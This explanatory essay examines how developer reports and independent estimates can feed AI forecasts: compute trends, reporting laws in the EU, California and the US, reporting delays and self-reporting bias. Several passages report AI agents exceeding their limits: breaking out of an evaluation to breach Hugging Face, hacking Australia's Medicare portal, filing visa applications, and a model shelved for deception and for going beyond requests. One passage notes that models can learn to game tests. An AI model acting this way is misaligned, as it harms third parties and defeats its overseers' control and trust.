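# Developer reports and independent estimates as data for AI forecasting

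## What AI forecasts need and what developers must report

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do at a future date, or when they will first manage a particular task. Governments use these forecasts to decide how early to regulate, and companies use them to order chips and electricity years ahead. Many numerical forecasts are trend forecasts, in which the forecaster gathers past figures for something that drives or measures AI progress, fits a growth rate, and projects it forward.

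The figures forecasters want are hard to get because the few companies that train the most capable models treat many of them as trade secrets. Two kinds of evidence have developed in response. A developer report is information that an AI company must give a government about its models, computing or incidents. An outside estimate is a figure that people outside the company derive from public or purchased evidence, such as a technical paper, a satellite photograph or a chip maker's sales.

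Critics object to using developer reports as forecasting data because the reports arrive late, tend to favor the company, cover few firms, and are triggered by computing thresholds whose meaning changes as the technology advances. Assessing these objections depends on knowing what a forecast needs and what the law requires companies to report.

### The quantities behind a trend forecast

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters like it because it is one number, comparable across models and years, and because performance has tended to rise with it. Training compute for frontier systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). That is about 4.5 times a year, or a doubling every five and a half months.

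Computing capacity is the stock of chips that makes the training possible. Analysts often count it in H100-equivalents, units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. Capacity sets a ceiling. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents that runs for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of its peak speed produces

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP,

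and a company with only that cluster cannot finish a run of 10^28 FLOP within a year, whatever it announces.

Training compute equals the money a developer spends on it multiplied by the operations each dollar buys, so a forecaster who knows budgets and chip prices can project compute before the chips arrive. Spending also gives some indication of when growth in compute must slow. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year, fourfold annual growth in compute requires budgets to nearly triple each year, and few budgets grow that fast for long.

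Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance, and it rises as methods improve. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. If training compute grows fourfold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Efficiency is harder to measure than the other inputs because researchers have to infer it from experiments or from comparisons between models of similar performance, and developers guard their newest methods most closely.

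The last quantity is measured capability, which forecasters are trying to predict. It may be a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) or a time horizon (how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing). Some forecasters fit capability to effective compute and then project compute forward. Others extrapolate capability directly.

### Level, growth rate and break

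Data on any of these quantities can do three jobs: fix the present level, fix the growth rate, and reveal a break in the trend. The simplest trend forecast is

x(t) = x₀ × g^t,

where x₀ is today's level, g the growth factor per year and t the number of years ahead. Suppose g is 4. A forecaster who sets x₀ too high by a factor of two will expect every milestone six months too early, because six months is the doubling time, and the mistake stays at six months however far ahead the milestone lies. A mistake in g compounds. With g at 3 instead of 4, the forecaster expects 9-fold growth after two years where the truth is 16-fold, and 81-fold after four years where the truth is 256-fold.

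The accuracy of a growth estimate depends more on how many years the figures cover than on how often they are reported. Suppose each figure is typically off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction and true growth is fourfold a year. Two figures a year apart give an estimate with a one-standard-error range of 2.3-fold to 7.1-fold. Four annual figures, which cover three years, narrow the range to 3.3 to 4.8. Thirteen quarterly figures over the same three years do only a little better, at 3.5 to 4.5. Frequent figures are more useful for detecting a lasting change in the growth rate, which might happen if developers ran short of electricity or if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research. With one figure a year, a forecaster may need two years to tell such a change from an error in a single figure.

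The type of error also matters. Random error scatters figures around the true value and averages out over many of them, while systematic bias pushes them in one direction and does not average out. If an outside analyst estimates the training compute of sixteen models and typically misses by a factor of two, sometimes high and sometimes low, the misses largely cancel, and the typical error of the average (on a logarithmic scale) shrinks to about 19 percent. If the developers instead report the sixteen figures precisely but all leave out fine-tuning, the later rounds of training, which makes up a third of the total, then every figure is two-thirds of the true value. The average is too low by the same proportion, and adding more models with the same omission would not correct it.

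The biased figures may still give the right growth rate if they always include two-thirds of the true compute, because dividing one year's figure by another's cancels that fraction. The growth rate will be wrong if the omitted share changes. For example, if the omitted fine-tuning rises from a third of total compute to half while the total grows 16-fold, the reports will show 12-fold growth.

### Three places to find the figures

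Developer reports have an advantage over other sources because the company knows its own training compute, chip count and test results for unreleased models. The law can require it to report these before anything becomes public. But the company chooses how to count, and the report usually goes to an official who must keep it confidential, so forecasters outside government may never see it.

Open datasets collect outside estimates in public tables. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, maintains some of the best known, covering models, chips and data centers. Anyone can check an entry and dispute it. The tables cover many firms and years, which makes them useful for estimating growth rates, but each entry depends on the evidence that is public.

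Intelligence here means information a government collects without the company's cooperation, such as satellite and infrared imagery, electricity records, intercepted messages, and reports from human sources. It can cover developers abroad who are not subject to domestic law. It tends to reveal more about buildings and power use than about models. Ansari notes that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared data center by its heat, but power use alone cannot show whether a data center is training AI or running, say, climate simulations.

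### The original case for government measurement

The argument that governments should gather such figures predates the current duties. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Whittlestone, at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, at the AI developer Anthropic, argued that officials kept learning about AI too late, through expert meetings that were too slow and haphazard. They wanted governments to use data on AI more like they use inflation figures, as a regular input to routine decisions.

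Whittlestone and Clark base their proposal on a distinction between measurement, which gathers information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring, which repeats the measurement over time so that officials can see change. Their list of things to monitor overlaps heavily with the forecaster's: benchmark results, computing costs, the size of training datasets, funding, and the share of talent, data and compute that each actor controls. Officials could estimate compute by reading published papers. Whittlestone and Clark thought that inputs such as compute might sometimes give earlier warning than performance scores.

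They mainly proposed that governments run a permanent program of outside estimates, without privileged access to companies. A footnote limits officials to what an ordinary customer could learn, although the paper allows that some security monitoring would draw on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry. This approach seemed more workable in 2021, when leading developers still published model sizes and training details in their papers. As companies have come to keep that information private, monitoring has become more important, but it has also become harder to justify limiting officials to what a customer could learn.

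Lawmakers have since overcome those barriers, but they have mostly asked for something other than monitoring. To help a trend forecaster, a reporting duty should periodically provide at least one of the five quantities to someone who can use it.

### The American compute reports

Executive order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest. Any company that trained or intended to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP had to tell the federal government about the training, who held the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), how the company protected them, and the results of safety tests. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, with networking above 100 gigabits per second.

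In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have notified the bureau of training runs and clusters above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then answered questions about them. Regular data on current and planned computing would have been close to ideal for forecasters inside government. Outsiders would have gained little, since the answers would have been confidential.

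The bureau never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari concludes from this episode that compute reporting is administratively workable, which seems generous. The bureau ran a pilot survey, but a pilot cannot show whether answers stay accurate and comparable from quarter to quarter. Ansari also acknowledges that nobody tested the answers' accuracy or completeness under adversarial conditions.

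### Europe's notice and technical file

Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute must notify the European Commission within two weeks, because the Act presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The notice must include enough information to show that the model passed this threshold. For each model, the Commission can therefore count on receiving only a date and a lower bound on compute.

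The technical documentation is more useful. Each provider of a general-purpose model must keep an up-to-date file that records, among other things, the computing resources used in training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Some free and open-source models are exempt if they pose no systemic risk. National authorities may request the file, and so may the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing these rules. Providers with this duty therefore hold the data needed for a training-compute series, but the Act does not require them to submit it at regular intervals.

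Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but lawyers disagree about which incidents this duty covers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of an internal evaluation and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, OpenAI reported the breach, but the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, even though the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover the event. The Commission's guidelines do count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that these guidelines are not binding, though they carry weight because the Commission is the Act's sole enforcer.

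*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Outsiders learned that the unreleased model existed, and something of what it could do, from an account of its misbehavior that OpenAI chose to publish. This incidental disclosure was the most useful result of the incident for forecasting.

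### California and the states that followed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. The law's most interesting provision for forecasters covers a developer's internal use of a model, before or without public release. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use.

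The office receives the summaries on a regular schedule, and they cover models that outsiders cannot see. However, the summaries are descriptions of risk. The statute sets no common scale and does not require a compute figure, so successive summaries from one company may have no measure in common that an official could plot, and summaries from different companies may not be comparable. A summary might still mention a capability result or how much of the company's research its models now do. An attentive official would learn something valuable from this, but the information would be confidential.

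SB 53 also requires a report within 15 days of a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours when their laws take effect at the beginning of 2027. They add that those laws define an incident in essentially the same narrow way, and that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the Hugging Face breach had not clearly met it. A forecaster should therefore conclude very little from a near-zero incident count in California.

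### Does the Super Intelligence Force's demand bind?

AI companies had no general federal duty to disclose dangerous incidents when those of 2026 began. In *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found in September that a company that discovered alarming behavior in testing might not have to disclose it to anyone unless the event also exposed data, hurt consumers, mattered to investors or fell under sector-specific rules.

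The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had signed an order on September 29 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". He also unveiled an accord with AI companies that day. A task force called the Super Intelligence Force followed within days. Its first case came on October 8, when Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The Force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy the harm.

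Accounts of the demand's legal standing differ. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the Force regards disclosure as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, and adds that the statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the directive a rare effort by this administration to exert more power over the companies. A week later the Force met formally, adopted its charter and started a 120-day clock that runs to mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, and that the president called the September accord "morally binding".

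Later evidence supports this. In mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the Force advised agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for 12 months to encourage voluntary reports. Emergent sells software and its news page is a weak source, but officials have little reason to offer incentives for reports they can already require. On November 30, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

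The demand is therefore not legally binding, as far as anyone has shown. The companies may comply anyway because they want federal contracts and goodwill, and Anthropic reported the visa applications before the Force had asked for anything.

Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, is building the channel through which the reports would be sent. The closest thing to a template for their contents is a set of voluntary practices that the standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published on October 16. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) defines the terms. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. A near-miss is an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a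 control incident without becoming one.

Hoefer expects a body of reports to show which failures recur, and that is plausible for safety engineering. Forecasters would also need a denominator, such as hours of agent activity. The count of near-misses will rise if agents become more capable, but also if companies run more of them or search their logs more thoroughly, and forecasters couldn't tell from the count alone which of these had happened.

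A separate executive order of June 2, 2026 directs agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. It also invites developers of the strongest models to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues stress in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that the order disclaims any licensing or preclearance requirement. If developers take part, officials with clearance could get a series of comparable test scores, but only for cyber abilities.

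### The bills before Congress

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with a text dated July 22. It would set the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning along with the original training run. It defines a "large" developer as one that took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers would have to send a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a summary of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. They would also have to register each year, listing their addresses, contacts and principal owners. Any developer above the compute threshold would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good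 reason to believe one had occurred.

The bill sorts companies by compute and spending, so every company near the thresholds would have to know both figures. But its reporting section doesn't require companies to report either one. The closest substitutes for forecasters would be the public list of registered developers, which would show roughly how many firms operate at that scale each year, and an annual report to Congress, starting in January 2028, with anonymized information on incidents.

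Merken and Scarcella describe other proposals with the same emphasis. One would require companies to report dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Another would let the Commerce Secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions against harm.

### How much of this is a time series

| Instrument | Forecastable quantity | How often | To whom | Status, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
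| Order 14110 and the proposed Commerce rule | Computing capacity; large training runs, current and planned | Quarterly | Commerce Department | Revoked; rule never finished |
| EU notice | Training compute, as a lower bound of 10^25 FLOP | Once per model | European Commission | In force |
| EU technical file | Training compute, training time, energy | On request | AI Office, national authorities | In force |
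| California internal-use summaries | None specified | Every three months or other set schedule | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| EU and California incident reports | None directly | Per incident | AI Office; Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| Super Intelligence Force demand | None directly | Per incident | Federal officials | No legal force shown |
| June 2026 order | Cyber capability | Per model | Federal agencies, classified | Voluntary |
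| FRONTIER Act | None in the reporting section | Every three months, yearly, per incident | Commerce Department | Bill |

The comparison is consistent with the common observation that these duties collect information about risks and incidents but seldom a time series. Europe requires compute figures but not on a regular schedule, while California requires regular reports that don't include compute. The United States abandoned the only instrument that required regular reporting of compute figures.

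Securities law partly fills the gap in spending data by requiring listed American companies to publish accounts every quarter. The capital expenditure figures in these accounts are the most regular data that any statute requires the industry to publish. Anthropic, which filed for a public offering in October 2026, will come under the same rules once listed. But the accounts do not separate training costs from the cost of serving customers, and the largest spenders build data centers for many purposes besides their own models.

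Incident reports are also useful. They are poor data for estimating a level or a growth rate, but a single report can reveal a break in a trend, as the Hugging Face case nearly did. When an agent does something no earlier model could do, that is evidence about capability even if nobody meant to measure it. Its usefulness depends on how soon the report arrives and who may read it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) asks governments to require, at a minimum, reports of AI capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and especially of progress in automating AI research. Of these, current American reporting duties clearly cover only incidents. Europe could collect more without a new law because the AI Office can already request a provider's technical file. If the Office requested the compute, energy and release-date entries twice a year from every provider of a model trained with more than 10^25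 FLOP, it would have a time series within two or three years. Each request would have to be for supervision under the AI Act. Confidentiality rules would stop the Office from sharing individual figures with outside forecasters, though it might be able to publish a total.

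## How long reports take compared with public releases

Delay is the most obvious objection to using developer reports for forecasting. If the AI Office requested technical files twice a year, its newest figures would be up to six months old by the time the next set arrived. Public releases are also late, because by the day a company releases a model, it has already trained and tested it and often used it in its own research. A report can therefore come before the release or months after it, depending mainly on which event the law counts the reporting deadline from.

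### Where the time goes

The reporting lag is the time between an event, such as the end of a training run, and the moment a forecaster can use data about it. With a developer report, some of that time passes before the company has to report anything, because the filing period may begin at release, or when the company discovers an incident, rather than at the event itself. The company then takes whatever time the law allows to file. The agency must open, check and record the filing. The data must then reach a forecaster, who may work in another department or have no right to see it.

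Outside estimates avoid the legal steps but rarely start before a model is public. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) explains that a model must be publicly known to enter the institute's dataset of notable models. Entries therefore lag behind the training runs, and undisclosed models never appear. After a release, analysts still need time to estimate the model's compute or test its capabilities.

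This lag can distort a growth rate as well as a level, because the most recent years in a public dataset are the least complete. The yearly count of notable models with known training compute has fallen slightly since 2021, but Epoch AI could not be sure how much of the fall was real. In its median scenario, it uses the data without adjusting for lag and projects growth of 18 percent a year, which gives 162 new models in 2030. In its aggressive scenario, it attributes the whole fall to reporting lag and projects growth of 25 percent a year, which gives 310.

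### One model from training to release

Suppose a company trains a model for three months, finishes in month 0, starts using the model internally in month 1 and releases it in month 5. Three months is realistic, since *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts current runs at up to three months or more. Suppose also that the company files every report at the deadline, quarterly reports are due a month after the quarter closes, the agency takes two weeks to process a filing, and a public dataset's maintainers add the model a month after release. The two-week and quarterly intervals resemble those in real reporting duties, and the other figures are round numbers for illustration.

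| Source | What starts the clock | Month filed or listed | Month an official forecaster can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week notice | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | −2.4 | −1.9 |
| Two-week notice | End of training | 0.5 | 1 |
| Quarterly report | Start of internal use | 2 to 5 | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| Two-week notice | Release | 5.5 | 6 |
| Quarterly report | Release | 6 to 9 | 6.5 to 9.5 |
| Public dataset | Release | 6 | 6 |

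The notice at 10^25 FLOP comes early because a large model passes that threshold soon after training starts. If the whole run uses 3 × 10^26 FLOP over 90 days at a steady rate, it reaches 10^25 on the third day, and the notice is due two weeks later. Europe's duty works roughly this way, assuming the company files before it puts the model on sale. But the company can't report what the model can do in such an early notice, because it doesn't know yet.

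A notice at the end of training reaches an official five months before the model appears in the public dataset. The quarterly report on internal use arrives between two weeks and three and a half months before the dataset, depending on when in the quarter the company starts using the model. That lead also depends on a long period of internal use. If the company released the model after two months instead of four, the quarterly report would reach the agency before the release only about a third of the time.

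When reporting time is counted from a model's release, both kinds of report arrive after the model is already public. They are then useful only for figures that the company left out of its announcement. Officials might still want those figures badly, but the reports would not give them early warning.

### What a few months of delay cost

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. They found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If the trend is steady, data that are L months old understate the current time horizon by a factor of

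2^(L / 3.6).

At the trend rate of growth, data three months old understate current time horizons by a factor of about 1.8, and data six months old by a factor of about 3.2. The best public models in the METR study reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. On the same trend, a forecaster using three-month-old data would have estimated about 15 hours, and one using six-month-old data would have estimated eight and a half.

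The doubling time seems reliable enough for this calculation. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A change of that size would put the six-month factor between 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons are much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of growth. A forecaster may therefore do better with a careful measurement from three months ago than with a rough one from last week.

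These factors also overstate the harm to a forecaster who knows how old the data are, because the forecaster can project a six-month-old figure forward at the usual growth rate. If the assumed doubling time is right to within 10 percent, the result will be off by about 10 to 14 percent, which is tolerable in this field.

Projecting a trend forward fails when the trend changes during the reporting lag. Suppose the doubling time fell to 1.8 months just after the last figure came in. Six months later, the true time horizon would have grown tenfold, while the forecaster's projection would have grown only 3.2-fold. Prompt reports are therefore most useful for detecting a change of pace and add rather little when the trend is steady.

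Chan and colleagues describe what may be the most extreme break of this kind. If AI systems took over all AI research, returns to research effort stayed near the estimates they cite, and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They stress that the estimates rest on limited data. If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor, time horizons would double every 11 days. A two-week-old figure would then be too low by a factor of 2.4, and a three-month-old figure by a factor of more than 300. Quarterly reports, which seem reasonable now, would be nearly useless for following such an episode, though they might capture its beginning.

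Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the METR trend exaggerates real progress, in which case delay would matter much less. Using data that OpenAI published about work inside the company, he finds that the length of tasks its models completed 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. If useful capability doubled only once a year, six-month-old data would be too low by a factor of 1.4, and almost any reporting schedule would be fast enough. Four months of figures from one company are weak evidence for a growth rate, but Naam is right that how much delay matters depends on which capability a forecaster is trying to predict.

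### Models that stay inside the company

The timeline above assumes that the model comes out in month 5, which has become a less safe assumption in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Employees are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If a company did that, a report triggered by release would never be due, and nobody outside the company could test the model.

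The sources are anonymous, and people who worry about safety may be inclined to stress the gap. But some of the evidence is public. Mills points out that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems. In May 2025, Epoch AI thought the largest models at any given time would probably be publicly known. Outsiders do still know that the strongest models exist, but they can't record a release date or measure the models.

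Little information may become public when a developer cancels a release, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra. The company planned to release the model in October 2026. It was expected to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), which relied on the Wall Street Journal. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), the Journal reported on September 28 that OpenAI had scrapped the release, and the company confirmed it the same day. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked of it.

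A forecaster could infer from this that a more autonomous model existed by September, but those accounts included no compute figure or test score to plot. If OpenAI had been required to file a notice when training ended, the model would have been on record whether or not it was released. A required quarterly report on internal use would also have recorded it, if staff were using it. Neither was required, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper.

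Withheld models can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose that capability keeps doubling every 3.6 months, but that over one year the gap between the end of training and release grows from five months to eleven. The best public model at the start of the year finished training five months before that point, and the best one at the end of the year finished eleven months before that point, so six months of progress separate them. Someone who tracked public releases would see a doubling time of 7.2 months and might conclude that progress had slowed. A company could correct this mistake by reporting the date training ended, which would take a single line.

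The best argument for relying on public evidence is that companies like to publicize their achievements. Outsiders learned what an unreleased Claude could do in mathematics because Anthropic presented the proof, without needing a filing. For such achievements, publicity will often be quicker than a quarterly report. It works less well for AI's ability to do AI research, the capability that Chan and colleagues most want governments to see. They note that companies use the relevant systems internally first, and that AI could take over much of AI research without outsiders noticing. Some companies voluntarily publish figures on this, but unevenly. Chan and colleagues also find that current mandatory reporting either covers such internal use poorly or does not specify what companies should measure.

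### The Medicare breach, day by day

The delays used so far in this section are assumptions, but real ones are available for a breach of an Australian government website in June 2026, because the government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one agency, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address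 for tip-offs from the public.

The agency's security team found the email almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech to the United Nations, Hollingworth (2026) reported on September 24 in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. He also told OpenAI's chief executive that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. Kobie (2026) quotes him in the title *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*.

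OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the breach, and it took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI therefore accounts for about 90 percent of the delay. But up to 54 days passed before the company found the breach, and a filing deadline would not have shortened that period. Under a 72-hour deadline like the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, counted from August 12, the report would have arrived on August 15, 57 days after the breach. To report much sooner, a developer would have to monitor its agents while they run instead of searching the logs weeks later.

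In mid-October the leaders of the American Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan reports that the system Emil Michael is building should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar events. It can do so only if the companies detect the events themselves and someone reads their messages promptly. In Australia, even a message about a breach of a government system went unread for a day and a half.

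The breach was evidence of what an internal agent could do in June, but the public did not learn of it until late September, 97 days later. At METR's doubling time, the time horizon of the best models grows by a factor of about 1.85 over that period, so the evidence was about an older generation of agents by the time it became public.

### Delay without end

Forecasters outside government must also wait for the agency to publish a report, and this delay usually matters more to them than the others. If the agency must keep the report confidential, the delay has no limit. For example, an official may see the end-of-training notice in month 1, while an outside forecaster waits until month 6 for the public dataset, just as they would if the company had never filed.

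Better access for independent evaluators only partly solves this. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research that month. That is very quick for this field. The report states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The evidence outsiders would need to reach their own conclusions may never be published.

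Anthropic's reason is fair, but for many figures it should weaken with age. At the current pace, the best models a year from now will have about ten times the time horizon of today's, and a rival would gain little from learning how much compute went into a model that far behind. A government could therefore publish training dates and compute totals 12 months after receiving them, instead of withholding them indefinitely, and keep descriptions of methods secret for longer. Year-old figures would be a poor guide to the present level but would still work well for estimating a growth rate.

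## How self-reporting distorts the figures

Year-old figures give a reliable growth rate only if companies counted the same things each year. A company that reports on itself can partly choose what to count, and it usually has a reason to prefer a higher or a lower number. Critics use the word "bias" for several different problems that result, and some make forecasts much less accurate than others do.

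### Errors, definitions, omissions and lies

A company can report wrong figures by mistake. For example, an engineer might calculate training compute from the chips' running time and peak speed. An H100's peak speed is twice as high at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, so using the 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run would halve the result. Benchmark scores become unreliable when the training data includes test questions. OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that it had inadvertently mixed several benchmarks into the training set (*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Issues in Science and Technology). Staff may also misjudge how much AI speeds up their work.

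Honest companies can report different numbers for the same thing because the rules leave a definition open to interpretation. Even if every figure a company publishes is correct, it may have left out unflattering ones, such as a poor benchmark score.

Deliberate misstatement is the most serious distortion and probably the rarest. An article in Issues in Science and Technology describes how Volkswagen engineers wrote software that recognized an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. No comparable case involving training compute is publicly known, though few regulators have had compute figures to check. The article also warns that an AI model can learn to do well under test conditions without anyone intending it. The developer would then honestly report a score that overstates how well the model performs in use.

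Forecasters who know how a company defines a figure can often correct for the definition, but to correct for a lie they need another way to measure the same thing.

### Which way the incentives push

Companies near a legal threshold have a reason to report less compute. In the EU, the developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must evaluate it, reduce its risks, track serious incidents and secure it against theft. A developer whose first estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP will want to look for operations it is allowed to leave out. A developer at 3 × 10^26 FLOP has no such reason, because no permitted omission would bring the total below the threshold.

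A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by changing how it trains. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that building on an existing model can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. The developer's compute figure would then be accurate, but a forecaster who inferred the model's capability from it would guess far too low. They show that this is possible, but not that any developer has done it. They also counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, so the leading developers were evidently not avoiding the threshold. The incentive to stay under it probably distorts smaller companies' figures more than those of frontier developers.

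Companies also have a reason to underreport safety problems, because reporting an incident can lead to an investigation, as it did for OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. A company can get a reassuring result on a test for dangerous abilities without falsifying anything, by giving the model fewer attempts or weaker tools.

Companies also have an incentive to report high figures, because investors and customers reward high benchmark scores, revenue and user numbers. The same ability, such as skill at finding software flaws, can be a selling point in a product launch and a hazard in a safety report. If a company gives a regulator a low figure and investors a high one for the same quantity, a forecaster can reasonably treat the two as the ends of a range.

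### What counts as training compute

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded, sets out its view in its *Issue Brief*. The two agree on much, including that every operation counts equally whatever its precision. The table applies both sets of rules to an invented model.

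| Activity | Compute used (10^25 FLOP) | Commission | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the final model | 10 | Count | Count |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | 3 | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating private synthetic data | 2 | Count | No stated rule |
| Discarded branches and failed experiments | 10 | Mostly leave out | Leave out |
| Training a teacher model | 20 | Leave out | No stated rule |

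The company used 45 × 10^25 FLOP. It could truthfully report 12 × 10^25 under the Commission's rules. It could report 10 × 10^25 under the Forum's rules if it assumed it could leave out whatever they don't mention.

The repeated calculations come from the way training works. A computer passes data forward through the model, then works backward to adjust the weights. It needs the intermediate results of the forward pass on the way back, and it can either store them or save memory by calculating them again. The Commission gives the usual approximation for large language models,

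C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters (weights) and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Two of the six operations belong to the forward pass and four to the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises six to eight, an increase of a third.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that these extra operations add nothing to the model's capability. That seems right for a forecaster who projects capability from compute. But an engineer who estimates compute from chip-hours and the speed the chips achieved will include the repeated operations unless someone subtracts them.

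The Forum's case for ignoring discarded branches is weaker. It reasons that developers do not explicitly include information from those branches in the final model. But the Commission counts compute spent on discarded samples in its rule for private synthetic data, which is training material that a model generates and the developer keeps to itself. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. A developer that trains ten branches and keeps the best also needed all ten, yet the Forum would count only one. The exclusion also makes it easy for a company near a threshold to lower its total by classing a large run as an abandoned branch.

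The Commission gives companies similar discretion when it exempts experiments that improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans", because each company decides which of its experiments qualify.

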